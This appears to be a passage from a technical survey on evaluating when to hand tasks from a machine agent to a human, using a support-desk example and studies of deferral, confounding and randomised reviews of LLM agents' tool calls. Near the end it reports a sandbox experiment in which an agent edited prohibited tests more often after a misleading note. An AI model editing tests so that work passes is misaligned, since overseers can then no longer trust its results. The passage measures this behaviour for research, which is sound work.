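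With more features, *g-estimation* finds the blips for all the decisions. It looks for coefficients such that, once the effect of the current decision is also removed, the corrected outcome is unrelated to which agent acted among tickets with the same history. Sawarni and colleagues show that if the switch probabilities are known, errors in the predictions they use to reduce noise don't bias the result.

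G-estimation still needs a correct model of the blips. Suppose the evaluator assumes that a step-1 handoff has the same effect on every ticket. With the off-track policy as the continuation, the true effects are +5.5 points for routine tickets and −7.5 for difficult ones. G-estimation would return a single effect of about −2.9, because it gives more weight to groups where the logging policy's handoff probability was closer to 50%. The evaluator would then estimate that the policy that sends routine tickets straight to humans and hands off difficult ones only when they go off track succeeds on 78.5% of tickets, when it actually succeeds on 84.0%. This policy would also rank below the plain off-track policy, estimated at 80.3% under the same model.

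Sawarni and colleagues checked their nested model by running nine review policies directly on a simulated retail support desk, 456 times each, with GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer in place of a human. They compared the results with the nested model's estimates from a separate set of 2,280 randomised tasks. The two 95% intervals overlapped for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell inside the nested model's interval for eight. This is encouraging, but all nine policies had positive estimated gains, so the test doesn't show whether the method would detect a harmful policy.

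### Handoffs that happen only once

A doubly robust estimate needs a new outcome model for each target policy, because *Q*ₜ depends on what the policy does later. Comparing hundreds of handoff rules would mean refitting the model hundreds of times, and two nearly identical rules could get noticeably different estimates because of chance differences between the fitted models. *Learning When-to-Treat Policies* (Nie, Brunskill and Wager, 2019) avoids both problems when the only decision is when to start a treatment that then continues, such as HIV drugs. A permanent handoff has the same structure.

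The method compares starting now with starting one step later. In the notation used here, with one kind of handoff:

- *now*ₜ(*h*) is the expected outcome if the human takes over at step *t* and keeps the task;
- *next*ₜ(*h*) is the expected outcome if the machine acts at step *t* and the human takes over at step *t* + 1, or never, if *t* is the last step.

Neither *now*ₜ nor *next*ₜ depends on the target policy, because each specifies who acts at every step. To get a policy's gain over the machine alone, sum *now*ₜ − *next*ₜ from the step where the policy would hand off to the end of the task, then average this sum over tasks as they would unfold if the machine acted throughout. If the policy hands off at step 3, the sum compares handing off at step 3 with step 4, then step 4 with step 5, and so on, up to never handing off. For the support desk's off-track policy, only step 2 contributes.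 The difference there is 40% − 10% = 30 points on the 26% of tickets that go off track, which gives the 7.8-point gain.

Nie and colleagues add a doubly robust correction and call the result the *advantage doubly robust* estimator. It can evaluate every candidate rule with one set of fitted models, and it does not assume that the current state summarises the past.

The method does assume that the logging policy sometimes started treatment in every state. The support desk's policy didn't, because it never handed off on-track tickets. This affects even the evaluation of the policy that hands off difficult tickets at step 1. That policy never hands off on-track tickets, but the method calculates its value through an intermediate comparison in which the human takes over every ticket at step 2. If the evaluator assumed a success rate for humans handling on-track tickets and used it consistently,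 the rate would cancel out of the sum, but the data couldn't correct it.

The method's theory also requires that handoffs be fairly rare at each step. In a ten-step task, the chance of a handoff at each step must stay below one in ten, so the log with a 5% chance per step would meet this requirement and the coin-toss log would not.

Nie and colleagues also assume that a policy that recommends treatment keeps recommending it if nobody acts. They point out that this is unrealistic if a patient dies in the meantime. At a support desk, the equivalent is a customer who gives up before a human arrives.

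### Deferring now or one step later

The sequential learning-to-defer method of Joshi and colleagues also compares deferring now with deferring one step later, but control can return to the machine after each step. It starts from records of experts at work and a fixed machine policy, and it builds a dynamics model. The method has four parts:

1. *Posterior over dynamics.* From the records, it estimates the range of dynamics that are consistent with the data, separately for each time step, so that the environment can change during a task. It then samples 200 complete dynamics models from that range.
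2. *Two values for each state.* Working backward from the last step, it computes the value in each sampled model if the expert acts now, and the value if the machine acts now. In both cases, the current version of the deferral policy makes the later decisions.
3. *Cost.* It subtracts a fixed cost *c* from the value of deferring.
4. *Threshold.* It defers if deferring now is better in more than a share *τ* of the sampled models.

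The threshold matters most when data are scarce. On the support desk, waiting to see whether a difficult ticket goes off track beats handing it off at step 1, by 67.5% to 60%. With 10,000 tickets, waiting would be better in nearly all sampled models. If a log of 100 tickets showed the same rates, an immediate handoff would still be better in roughly a third of them. The method would then hand off the ticket with *τ* = 0.2 but wait with *τ* = 0.4. A low threshold therefore makes the method hand off whenever there is little evidence for the machine.

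Joshi and colleagues tested the method in four settings. The values are total rewards, without the cost of deferral, so they are comparable within a row but not between rows:

| Test | Machine alone | Expert alone | Machine with deferral | Steps deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −1.80 | 5.49 | 8.03 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.93 | 40% |
| HIV records, first case | 5.84 | 14.12 | 14.79 | 34% |
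| HIV records, second case | 3.29 | 5.63 | 8.75 | 46% |

The synthetic test is a 15-step task with eight states, one of which carries a penalty. The machine is designed to choose actions that lead toward the penalty in certain places, so it is known where deferral should help. In the diabetes test, the patient's characteristics drift during the day, but the machine's policy comes from patients whose characteristics stay constant.

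Looking ahead helped on the synthetic task but made no clear difference on the diabetes simulator. A version of the method that considered only the immediate reward scored 5.58 on the synthetic task, no better than the expert. On the simulator it scored 36.82, indistinguishable from the full method. Deferral mattered there, but its timing apparently had no long-term consequences.

No person responded to a deferral in any of the four tests. The experts in the synthetic and diabetes tests were simulated policies. In the HIV tests, deferring meant switching to a course of drugs that clinical collaborators had specified. The results therefore show how much a fixed alternative policy would help under the assumed dynamics, but not how a clinician would act after receiving a patient partway through someone else's treatment.

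### How the HIV values were computed

For the synthetic and diabetes tests, Joshi and colleagues scored each policy by running 1,000 simulated trajectories under the true dynamics. The true dynamics are unknown for the HIV records, which cover 32,960 patients, so the researchers simulated trajectories under dynamics they estimated from the data by maximum likelihood. They acknowledge in the appendix, where they describe this method, that the results may be biased if the estimate is.

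The method chose the policy using 200 sampled models and scored it using a single best-fitting model. But the paper describes both as estimates from patient records and does not report holding out any patients for the scoring. A best-fitting model will usually lie near the centre of the range the samples came from. If the records misrepresent how a drug affects patients, the sampled models and the best-fitting model are likely to share the error. An error that led the method to choose a policy would then also make that policy score well.

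The scores of 14.79 and 8.75 are thus a model's predictions about a policy that a closely related model selected. The paper's margins of error come from repeated simulated runs, so they probably leave out errors in the dynamics model. Those errors could be large. When the method used one sampled model instead of 200, its score fell from 14.79 to 9.31 in the first case and from 8.75 to 6.49 in the second, while the synthetic and diabetes scores barely changed. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the HIV dynamics are much less certain. A more convincing evaluation would split the patients, choose the policy on one part, and score it on the other with a method that doesn't rely on the same dynamics model.

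### Choosing an estimator

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in thousands of experiments across eight simulated environments, ranging from small graphs to a video game. No method was consistently best. The top method came within 10% of the lowest error in only 30% of conditions. It combined fitted Q evaluation with a rule for switching between doubly robust correction and the model's predictions partway through a task. Fitted Q evaluation alone was second, at 23.7%. Explicit dynamics models did well in small environments with plenty of data but were among the worst when states were complex, which Voloshin and colleagues attribute partly to errors that compound over long tasks.

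Their results suggest four questions for a switching log:

- *Does the recorded state contain what matters?* When the researchers hid part of the state, methods that combine a model with weights did much better than models alone. Logs of human decisions often have this problem.
- *Are the switch probabilities known?* If the evaluator has to estimate them from a small log, the combined methods can do worse than fitted Q evaluation alone.
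- *How noisy are the outcomes?* Noise hurts the combined methods more, because the weights amplify it.
- *How different are the policies?* In one pair of experiments, making the task longer increased the error about tenfold, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies increased it about a hundredfold.

In the video game, where tasks had 1,000 steps and rewards were rare, no model-based or regression method convincingly beat the naive average of the logged results. A long support conversation with one outcome at the end has the same two difficulties. None of the environments contained a human, so these rankings are at best a rough guide to how the methods would perform on switching logs.

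Some practitioners still prefer weights. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses per-decision weights to evaluate its retrieval policies. It notes that a simulator built from the old policy's data may be fitted mostly to situations that rarely arise under the new policy, which would give precise estimates with uncontrolled bias.

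An evaluator would rather choose an estimator using the log at hand than by analogy with a benchmark, but the true value of the target policy is unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against it. In *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2024) use an unbiased but noisy estimate in place of the true value. They split the log many times, compute each candidate estimate on one part and an unbiased estimate, such as plain weighting, on the other, and prefer the candidate that is closest to the unbiased one on average. They also penalise candidates whose errors vary a lot between splits and give more data to whichever of the two estimates is noisier.

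The method is for single decisions, but the comparison also makes sense for a two-step desk. On half of the support desk's log, plain weighting gives 80.7% with a standard error of 1.2 points, so the pooled model's 86.3% is clearly too high. With a log of 500 tickets, the standard error on half of it would be 5.2 points, which is too large for the check to detect the mistake. For long tasks, the plain estimate is usually too noisy to check the model.

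Cief and colleagues also describe an older way to choose an estimator, which suits organisations that have changed their switching rule. If the desk ran one rule in spring and another in summer, the evaluator can use each estimator to predict the summer result from the spring log and see which comes closest. The tickets must be comparable across the two seasons, and an estimator that predicts one policy well may still do badly on a policy that differs more from the log.

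For longer tasks, a model's values can be checked for consistency from one step to the next on held-out tickets, but the usual measure, the squared difference between successive predictions, can give a wrong model a better score than the correct one. For difficult tickets under the off-track policy, the correct values at step 2 are 95% on track and 40% off track. Adding the average squared errors of both steps gives 0.219 for the correct model and 0.182 for a wrong model that predicts 81% and 54%. The wrong model has the lower error because its predictions change less between steps, even though the larger changes predicted by the correct model really happen.

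van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, avoid the problem by not squaring the differences. In a correct model the differences average zero, and they still do after multiplication by any function of the current state and action. For each candidate model, the method multiplies its differences by the gap between its predictions and those of a rival, averages the result over held-out data, and subtracts a penalty that depends on the size of the gap. The candidate with the smallest worst-case score wins. In tests on simulated control tasks, it was competitive with a similar tournament from 2025 and often more accurate on one of them. The theory assumes that the recorded state captures everything relevant from the past, so a log that leaves out the customer's patience could mislead the tournament as well as the models it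 compares.

An evaluator can also run several estimators and examine why they disagree. For the policy where a human finishes every ticket that the machine starts, the estimates range from 10.4% with plain weighting to 61.7% with the pooled outcome model. A spread that wide would lead the evaluator to the gap in the log. Agreement is weaker evidence, since estimators that use the same incomplete history can all be wrong in the same way.

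## When the reasons for a takeover were not recorded

The estimates so far assume that the log contains every reason for a switch that also affects the outcome. This is often reasonable for handoffs that software starts, because the evaluator can look up what the software used. Takeovers are harder because the person who starts one can see, hear or remember things that are not logged. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives the example of a customer service representative who considers the emotion in a caller's voice when offering compensation, although the old computer system has nowhere to record it. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) describes how doctors also act on unrecorded information, such as how a patient looks or what the patient tells them, and how automated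 systems in technology firms can also depend on unlogged features.

Weights and outcome models can't correct for a reason that isn't in the data, and neither can a larger log. An evaluator can instead assume a limit on how strongly the hidden reasons influenced the switch, and calculate the range of answers possible under that limit.

### One log, three explanations

Suppose that operators at the support desk, and not a random rule, chose which half of the off-track tickets to take over. The log is the same as before. Humans took over 770 off-track tickets and solved 40% of them, and the machine kept the other 770 and solved 10%. These figures are compatible with very different choices by the operators:

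| How operators chose | Human, tickets taken (logged) | Human, tickets left (unseen) | Machine, tickets taken (unseen) | Machine, tickets left (logged) | Effect of a takeover, all off-track tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without regard to the outcome | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | +30 points |
| Took the most recoverable tickets | 40% | 20% | 20% | 10% | +15 points |
| Took the least recoverable tickets | 40% | 70% | 5% | 10% | +47.5 points |

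In the second row, operators might have stepped in when the customer still sounded patient. Patient customers are easier for anyone to help, so the log makes takeovers look twice as useful as they are. In the third row, operators stepped in only when a customer was about to give up, so the log understates how much humans could help the other customers.

The difference matters if the desk is considering handing off the 770 tickets that operators left with the machine. Based on the log, the desk would expect 231 more successes, but the true number would be 77 in the second row and 462 in the third.

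### Limiting the influence of hidden reasons

The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Gao and Yin take from work by Tan in 2006, puts a number on how much the hidden reasons could matter. Let *e*(*h*) be the probability of a takeover that the evaluator estimates from the recorded history, and let *e*(*h*, *u*) be the true probability once we also know the hidden circumstances *u*. The model assumes that the odds of a takeover, meaning its probability divided by the probability of no takeover, differ between the two by at most a factor Λ:

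1/Λ ≤ [*e*(*h*, *u*) / (1 − *e*(*h*, *u*))] ÷ [*e*(*h*) / (1 − *e*(*h*))] ≤ Λ

If Λ is 1, the hidden circumstances had no influence on takeovers. Operators took over one in two off-track tickets, so the estimated odds of a takeover are 1. With Λ = 2, the true probability of a takeover for any one of these tickets lies between 33% and 67%, and with Λ = 4 it lies between 20% and 80%.

To get from odds to success rates, let *u* be whether a human would solve the ticket. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the middle then equals the human success rate on the tickets that operators took divided by the rate they would have had on the tickets they left. The two success rates can therefore differ by at most a factor of Λ, and so can the two failure rates. For Λ = 2:

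1. Humans solved 40% of the tickets they took, so they would have solved at least 20% of those they left. Averaging the two halves gives 30%.
2. Humans failed on 60% of the tickets they took, so they would have failed on at least 30% of those they left and solved at most 70%. The average is then 55%.
3. The machine solved 10% of the tickets it kept, so it would have solved between 5% and 20% of those it lost. Its average lies between 7.5% and 15%.

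Repeating the calculation for other values of Λ gives:

| Λ | Human success, all off-track tickets | Machine success, all off-track tickets | Effect of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | +30 points |
| 2 | 30% to 55% | 7.5% to 15% | +15 to +47.5 |
| 3 | 26.7% to 60% | 6.7% to 20% | +6.7 to +53.3 |
| 4 | 25% to 62.5% | 6.3% to 25% | 0 to +56.3 |
| No limit | 20% to 70% | 5% to 55% | −35 to +65 |

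The two ranges meet at Λ = 4, where each agent might succeed on 25% of tickets. If Λ is larger, the log is no longer enough to show that takeovers help on average. With no limit on Λ, the range for the effect is 100 points wide, as it is for any single decision that ends in success or failure, so it always includes zero. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, which, unlike the width of these ranges, shrinks as the log grows.

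The same bounds apply to whole policies. If the hidden reasons matter only at step 2 and Λ = 2, the policy that hands off every off-track ticket succeeds on between 78.1% and 84.6% of tickets. Weighting alone gives an estimate of 80.7%. The policy's gain over the machine alone is between 3.9 and 12.4 percentage points. The desk's current policy succeeds on 77.2% of tickets for any Λ, because the log records what happened under it.

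### Judging whether a factor is plausible

Λ can't be determined from the data, because it measures the influence of something the data don't include. Namkoong and colleagues suggest calculating how large Λ would have to be to overturn a conclusion, which statisticians call the *design sensitivity*, and asking the people who made the decisions what value is plausible. Parbhoo and colleagues also think domain experts should estimate the amount of confounding.

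The finding that humans do better than the machine on off-track tickets holds up to Λ = 4, but the finding that handing off every off-track ticket would be better than the current policy holds only up to about Λ = 3.

To choose Λ, one can ask the operators how they treat tickets that look alike in the log. If they would take over the most promising ones four times out of five and the least promising ones one time in five, Λ is about 4. If an operator always takes over when a customer mentions a lawyer, and the log doesn't record the mention, the true probability of a takeover is 100% for those tickets and no finite Λ is large enough.

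Gao and Yin propose using recorded features to gauge how much a hidden reason could matter. The evaluator leaves one feature out, estimates the switch probabilities again and sees how far the odds move. At step 1 of the support desk, the 26% estimate that ignores difficulty misstates the odds of a handoff by a factor of about 3.2 for routine tickets and 2.8 for difficult ones. A hidden reason as influential as difficulty would therefore leave humans ahead of the machine on off-track tickets, but it would cast doubt on the improvement over the current policy. This comparison is only a rough guide, because operators may follow a different rule at step 2 than at step 1, and a hidden reason can be stronger than any recorded one.

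A desk could also have two operators judge the same tickets independently. If they choose at random among tickets with the same record, they will agree half the time. If they respond to the same unrecorded cues, they could agree on up to 56% of tickets with Λ = 2 and up to 68% with Λ = 4. Agreement on 90% would suggest that they share a strong reason missing from the log, though that reason may not affect the outcome. Low agreement is less informative because each operator may be responding to different cues.

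### Learning when to defer despite hidden reasons

Gao and Yin use the sensitivity model in a system that learns which cases to send to a human. Their data, like the data for the router of Gao and colleagues described earlier, come from humans working alone, so the hidden reasons affect which action the human chose. Their factor, Γ, limits how far those reasons could have changed the odds of each action.

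The system minimises the combined loss of the human and machine, including the cost of the human's time. As with the earlier router, only the cases that the machine decides need weights, so the assumption about hidden reasons matters only for those cases. If the ordinary weight is *W*, the true weight lies between 1 + (*W* − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(*W* − 1). In each round of training, the method finds the weights within these limits that make the system's estimated loss highest relative to a baseline policy, then adjusts the router and the machine to do better under those weights.

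These limits are looser than they could be because Gao and Yin's weighting doesn't require the weights to add up to the number of tickets. On the off-track tickets, it would put human success between 25% and 57% for a factor of 2, compared with 30% to 55% above. Gao and Yin mention tighter limits as future work.

Their toy example shows how hidden reasons can lead an evaluator to replace a human who is doing well. The losses are restated here as scores, so higher is better. A hidden factor is present in half of all cases. When it is present, action A scores 2 and action B scores 0. When it is absent, A scores 0 and B scores 1. The human picks the better action 80% of the time and averages 1.2, while always choosing A would average 1.0. In the log, however, A averages 1.6, because the human chose it mostly when it worked. An evaluator who ignored the hidden factor would replace the human with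 a machine that always chooses A. With Γ = 4, the worst-case average for A is 1.0, below the human's 1.2, so the method keeps the human.

Gao and Yin tested the method on four kinds of data:

- *Simulated cases*, with a true factor of about 12 and no cost for human decisions.
- *Credit applications*, 10,459 of them from homeowners. Three simulated loan officers made the decisions, two with a factor of about 1.1 and one with 2.7.
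- *Stroke patients*, 7,288 from a published trial of aspirin with or without heparin. Three simulated doctors with the same factors chose the treatments, and a fitted model supplied the outcomes of treatments that patients didn't receive.
- *Sentence labels* from five real annotators. The researchers created the confounding by deleting the best 20% of outcomes under one action and the worst 20% under the other.

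On the simulated cases, the human-machine team did better than the humans alone when the assumed factor was close to the true one. A version that allowed for hidden reasons but could not defer to a human did worse than the humans at almost every setting. On the credit and stroke data, the method did best with the correct factors. Assuming factors that were too large reduced its gains but did not eliminate them. A method that ignored hidden reasons improved on the baseline for credit, but not consistently for stroke. On the sentence labels, the method that allowed for hidden reasons and could defer to a human had the best results over a wide range of assumed factors. The researchers controlled the confounding in all four tests, so the results don't show how often a real organisation could choose a suitable factor.

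The paper also gives a guarantee relative to the current human policy. If the system's worst-case loss is lower than the humans' recorded loss by more than a margin that shrinks as the log grows, then with high probability its true loss is also lower than theirs. The method can always match the humans by sending them every case, so it never has to choose a system whose worst-case loss is higher than theirs. The guarantee holds only if the true weights lie within the assumed limits and every action had some minimum chance of being chosen, whatever the hidden circumstances. It also assumes that people perform as well on the cases the router sends them as they did in the log. The experiments trained the system to improve on a policy of never treating anyone, so they don't directly test the guarantee against humans.

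Unrecorded reasons can also justify keeping the human. Gao and Yin show that if a person uses unrecorded information well enough, even the best possible machine limited to the recorded features should defer to that person.

### Hidden reasons at every step

The bounds above allow for hidden reasons at one decision. In a long task, an operator can decide again at every step, and the possible error multiplies from step to step. Suppose operators made the choices in the ten-step coin-toss log and Λ = 2 applied at each step. A matching trajectory would have an ordinary weight of 1,024, but its true weight could be anywhere from about 58 to 59,000.

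Namkoong and colleagues use a slightly different factor, also called Γ, which compares two cases with the same recorded history but different hidden circumstances. A marginal factor of Λ allows these to differ by up to Λ². In their example, the choices have no effect on the outcome at all. In terms of takeovers, half of all customers are patient and end up satisfied whoever helps them, and the other half never do. With Γ = 2, operators take each step themselves 59% of the time if the customer is patient and 41% otherwise. The log then gives these estimates:

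| Steps in the task | Human acts at every step | Machine acts at every step | True value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% | 50% |
| 5 | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | 50% |

A modest influence from unrecorded reasons distorts the evaluation of a single decision only a little, but over ten decisions it makes a useless intervention look almost perfect. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that if unrecorded reasons can affect every decision, the result of an off-policy evaluation is almost always open to question.

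The lower bound can be much tighter if hidden reasons affect only one known decision. The main example is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When a patient arrives in hospital, unrecorded conditions may influence whether doctors give antibiotics immediately, but afterwards the team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. A crude lower bound divides every weighted success by Γ, so 40% becomes 20% with Γ = 2. The tighter bound applies the uncertainty only to the cases that received a different choice, and keeps the recorded outcomes for the rest. On the support desk, this would raise the lower bound for human success on off-track tickets to 32.5%.

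In a simulation of sepsis treatment with a simulated hidden factor and a true Γ of 5, the method showed that starting with antibiotics was better than starting without them for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. The crude bound showed this only up to 1.75. The method still needs overlap, which Namkoong and colleagues found became a problem beyond about ten steps.

The single-decision model would suit a support desk where a supervisor looks at each ticket on arrival and software makes the later switches by known rules. It doesn't suit settings where a person can take over at any time, such as an operator watching conversations or a driver in an automated car, because leaving the machine in control is also a decision that may depend on something unrecorded.

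Two other papers address repeated confounding under different restrictions. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives ranges for a policy's value in tasks with no fixed end and demonstrates them on a small simulated grid. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) assumes the logging policy follows the same rule at every step and can use a part of the state that was not logged. The target policy can use only the logged part, the only part available to a policy run by software.

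### What to record at a takeover

An organisation can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording more when operators make their decisions. Three additions are especially useful.

The operator should choose a reason from a short menu at the time of the takeover, for example "customer upset", "machine misunderstood" or "policy exception". A reason written down after the ticket closes may reflect how the ticket ended. The desk also needs to ask about a sample of the tickets that operators chose to leave with the machine. Otherwise, the log will show that a customer was upset only when an operator took over, and the evaluator won't be able to find upset customers who stayed with the machine for comparison.

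A snapshot of the operator's screen at every decision, including decisions to leave the machine in control, lets the evaluator extract features that nobody thought of in advance. It doesn't capture tone of voice or the operator's memory of a customer. If the snapshots contain everything that influenced the operators, the evaluator can compare tickets with the same screen and use the ordinary estimates. If they contain most of it, a smaller Λ becomes plausible.

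Before the switch, the operator can record what they intend to do, even if they note only whether they would take over or leave the machine in control. If this is recorded before anyone knows who will act, it partly reveals hidden reasons that the operator may not be able to put into words.

### Using the operator's intention as evidence

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, develop the idea with a casino that has two slot machines. Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, but they would win 45% of the time if they played the other machine. Hidden factors influence both which machine attracts a player and which one pays out, so the player's inclination carries information about those factors, even if the player knows nothing of them. A trial that assigned machines at random and ignored inclinations would find no difference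 between the machines. Each would pay 30%, the average of the two rates. (The paper prints 15% for this case, which its other figures rule out.)

At the support desk, recorded intentions would show which off-track tickets operators want to take over and which they want to leave to the machine. This adds information only when something other than the operator decides who acts, because otherwise intention and action are the same. Ideally, a random draw decides, as the next section covers.

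With only two agents, an ordinary randomised sample can make up for unrecorded intentions. Suppose the machine solves 15% of a random sample of off-track tickets. It solved 10% of the half that operators left with it, so it must be able to solve 20% of the half they took. Bareinboim and colleagues explain that with more than two options, a log and an ordinary trial together generally can't determine these rates without further assumptions. In that case, the system has to record each intention just before the person acts, because people change their minds while they deliberate, and randomise after that.

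They also show that the best policy that uses intentions is never worse than the best one that ignores them, and that the two are equally good if nothing hidden affects both the choice and the outcome. This suggests a check for the support desk when a random draw decides who acts. If there are no such hidden factors, tickets with the same record and the same agent should succeed equally often whatever the operator intended. A clear difference would mean that operators see something relevant that the log doesn't record.

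Bareinboim and colleagues apply the idea to *transfer of control*. At each step, the system uses the recorded state to decide whether to consult the human. If it does, it bases its action on both the state and the human's intended action. Otherwise, it uses the state alone. The system can consult the human for at most a share *δ* of the running time. A car, for example, might ask the driver for input during no more than 10% of a journey. Unlike in a handoff, the system uses the human's intention as information and may act against it.

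They test this in a small simulation of a shop that decides when to restock. With unlimited consultation, the best policy always does the opposite of what the manager intends. With a consultation budget of 10%, the policy does only a little better than the best policy that never consults the manager, and with 90% it does about as well as with unlimited consultation. The simulated manager is a fixed formula that responds to hidden conditions. Real operators might change their answers once they learned that the system sometimes does the opposite, and their stated intentions would then no longer mean what they did in the data the system learned from.

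## Collecting the outcomes the log lacks

The support desk's log contains no human takeover of an on-track ticket, and it may lack some of the reasons staff switched. Recording more tickets under the same rule would not fill either gap, so the desk has to collect different data. It can randomize some switches, replay a task to a saved state and try both agents from there, simulate what the machine would have done after a takeover, or ask experts what would have happened.

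### Letting chance decide some switches

A random draw rules out unrecorded reasons for a switch, as explained earlier, and creates overlap wherever it can pick either agent.

Suppose the support desk hands a random 5% of on-track tickets to a human, or about 293 of the 5,860 in a log of 10,000. With the old log, the success rate of the policy where the machine starts and a human finishes every ticket could be anywhere from 10.4% to 84.4%. If humans solve 95% of on-track tickets, as the machine does, the estimate from the new log would be 80.7%, give or take about 2 points. If each handoff counts as a loss of 0.05 of a success, the 293 extra handoffs are equivalent to losing about 15 successes. An experiment this small could easily miss a difference of two or three points between the human and machine success rates for on-track tickets.

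Randomising loses more successes where one agent is clearly worse. The desk's coin toss on off-track tickets left 770 of them with the machine and lost 231 successes. Once the evaluator knows that humans do better on these tickets, the desk could leave the machine only 5% of all off-track tickets. That would lose about 23 successes and still show roughly whether a new version of the machine had improved. The estimate would be rough because it would be based on only 77 tickets.

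### Where a random draw is acceptable

A desk should randomise only the decisions where it would be content with either agent. In practice this takes four steps:

1. *Write the eligibility rule in advance.* It should exclude tickets that a human must handle, such as a threat of self-harm or a refund above the machine's authority, and moments when no human is free. The rule can use only what the system knows at the time of the decision.
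2. *Ask the operator first.* The operator records which agent they would choose, and may veto the draw if one choice looks unsafe. A vetoed ticket leaves the experiment, and the log records the veto.
3. *Draw and record.* The log needs the probability, the result of the draw and the agent who then acted.
4. *Keep the draw binding.* If staff override some draws afterwards, a comparison by the agent who acted brings the unrecorded reasons back. A comparison by the agent drawn stays valid, but it measures the effect of the draw, which overrides dilute.

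Recording the operator's choice takes very little effort and adds a lot of information, because it would show which of the previous section's three explanations of the off-track success rates is right. If operators want to take half of the 1,540 off-track tickets, assigning all 1,540 by a fair coin toss splits both the wanted and the unwanted tickets between humans and the machine, giving four groups of about 385. If operators had been picking the most recoverable tickets, humans would succeed on 40% of the wanted ones and 20% of the unwanted ones. That difference would be easy to see, since its standard error is about 3 points. In that case, the coin toss would produce about 39 fewer successes than letting the operators choose.

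The result covers only the eligible tickets. If operators veto the random draw on the tickets where a human would help most, the experiment will understate the value of handoffs for the desk as a whole. Staff who know that some of their tickets are assigned at random may also work differently from staff who chose their tickets.

### Randomised reviews of an agent's tool calls

Sawarni and colleagues have run the most detailed experiments of this kind on language-model agents, using simulated environments with a language model in place of the human. In the retail support test, an agent handled 114 customer-service tasks and 114 variants of them ten times each, for a total of 2,280 trajectories. Whenever the agent proposed a tool call, such as cancelling an order, the system froze the proposal and tossed a fair coin to decide whether to execute it directly or send it for review. The reviewer,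 GPT-6 Luna, was given the store's policy, the conversation and the proposal, but could not query the database. It could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the customers' messages.

With GPT-5 nano as the agent, reviews raised task success both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. The gains were clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but not for changing payments. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect over all reading calls was close to zero, although reviewing calls that looked up account details helped. Reviews can therefore help with a few kinds of decisions even when their average effect over a broad class is small.

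One randomised data set can be used to evaluate many policies. The nested-model estimates for nine review policies all came from the same 2,280 randomised trajectories. The direct check described earlier, which largely confirmed those estimates, took 4,104 runs. Evaluating a tenth policy would take another 456 runs if done directly, but no new randomised data if done with the nested model.

The second test used ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with 33 tools, and 3,096 trajectories per agent. The outcome was a score for how closely the agent met the task's requirements. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls related to time and calculations raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Reviewing calls to one tool in this group, which builds a timestamp from a date and time, raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). Reviewing only that tool's calls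 seems better than reviewing the whole group, but the two intervals overlap.

Sawarni and colleagues reported effects for 49 groups of calls and did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect, we would expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero. Sawarni and colleagues recommend using the estimates to pick targets, then testing those targets in separate randomised trials with the comparison fixed in advance.

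Randomisation can also measure harm. In a third experiment, the agent Qwen3.5 Flash tried to solve programming problems, some with contradictory tests. After a failed submission, a coin toss decided whether it received a neutral note or one that encouraged it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. The misleading note raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when one attempt remained. No organisation would randomise such notes among real users, but a sandbox experiment can show when an agent is easiest to mislead, and so where a human check might matter most.

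Several limits apply to these experiments:

- The estimates of policy gains depend on a correct nested model, as discussed earlier. For ToolSandbox, the researchers settled on the model's structure after examining which coefficients had little data, and the intervals don't reflect that choice.
- The agents were small models on established benchmarks. Sawarni and colleagues say that it is unclear whether the effects would shrink or change in kind with stronger agents.
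- The coin toss happened at fixed points that software can recognise, such as a proposed tool call. A support desk may want to hand off when the machine contradicts itself or sounds too sure. Another system would have to detect that moment during the conversation, before the draw.
- The reviewer checked one step and the agent then carried on, so the results don't show what happens when the newcomer takes over the rest of the task.

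### Replaying a task and running both branches

A randomised experiment still observes only one agent per decision, and learns about the other from similar tasks. In an environment that software can reset, an evaluator can observe both. Zhang and colleagues call their procedure *prefix branching*:

1. Let an agent attempt a task and save the trajectory.
2. Pick a decision point and replay the recorded actions up to it. Discard the replay if it differs from the original run at any step.
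3. From that point, run every option to its end. In the main tests, the agent continued, an expert took over, or the task stopped.
4. Score each branch. In ALFWorld, the text simulation of household chores, success counts +1, failure −1 and stopping 0, with small charges for handoffs and steps.

The branches give a direct measure of a switching rule's *regret*, which is the score of the best branch minus the score of the branch that the rule chose, averaged over decision points. They also provide training labels that an ordinary log does not have. Zhang and colleagues used this to find out how much depends on the label. They kept the same 26 features of the history, the same kind of predictor and the same kind of threshold rule, and changed only what the predictor learned to predict:

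| What the predictor learned | Regret, 26 main runs | Regret, 8 runs with mostly mid-task decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| The score from continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether a handoff succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| The score from a handoff minus the score from continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| The score from a handoff | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both scores, kept separate | 0.069 | 0.095 |

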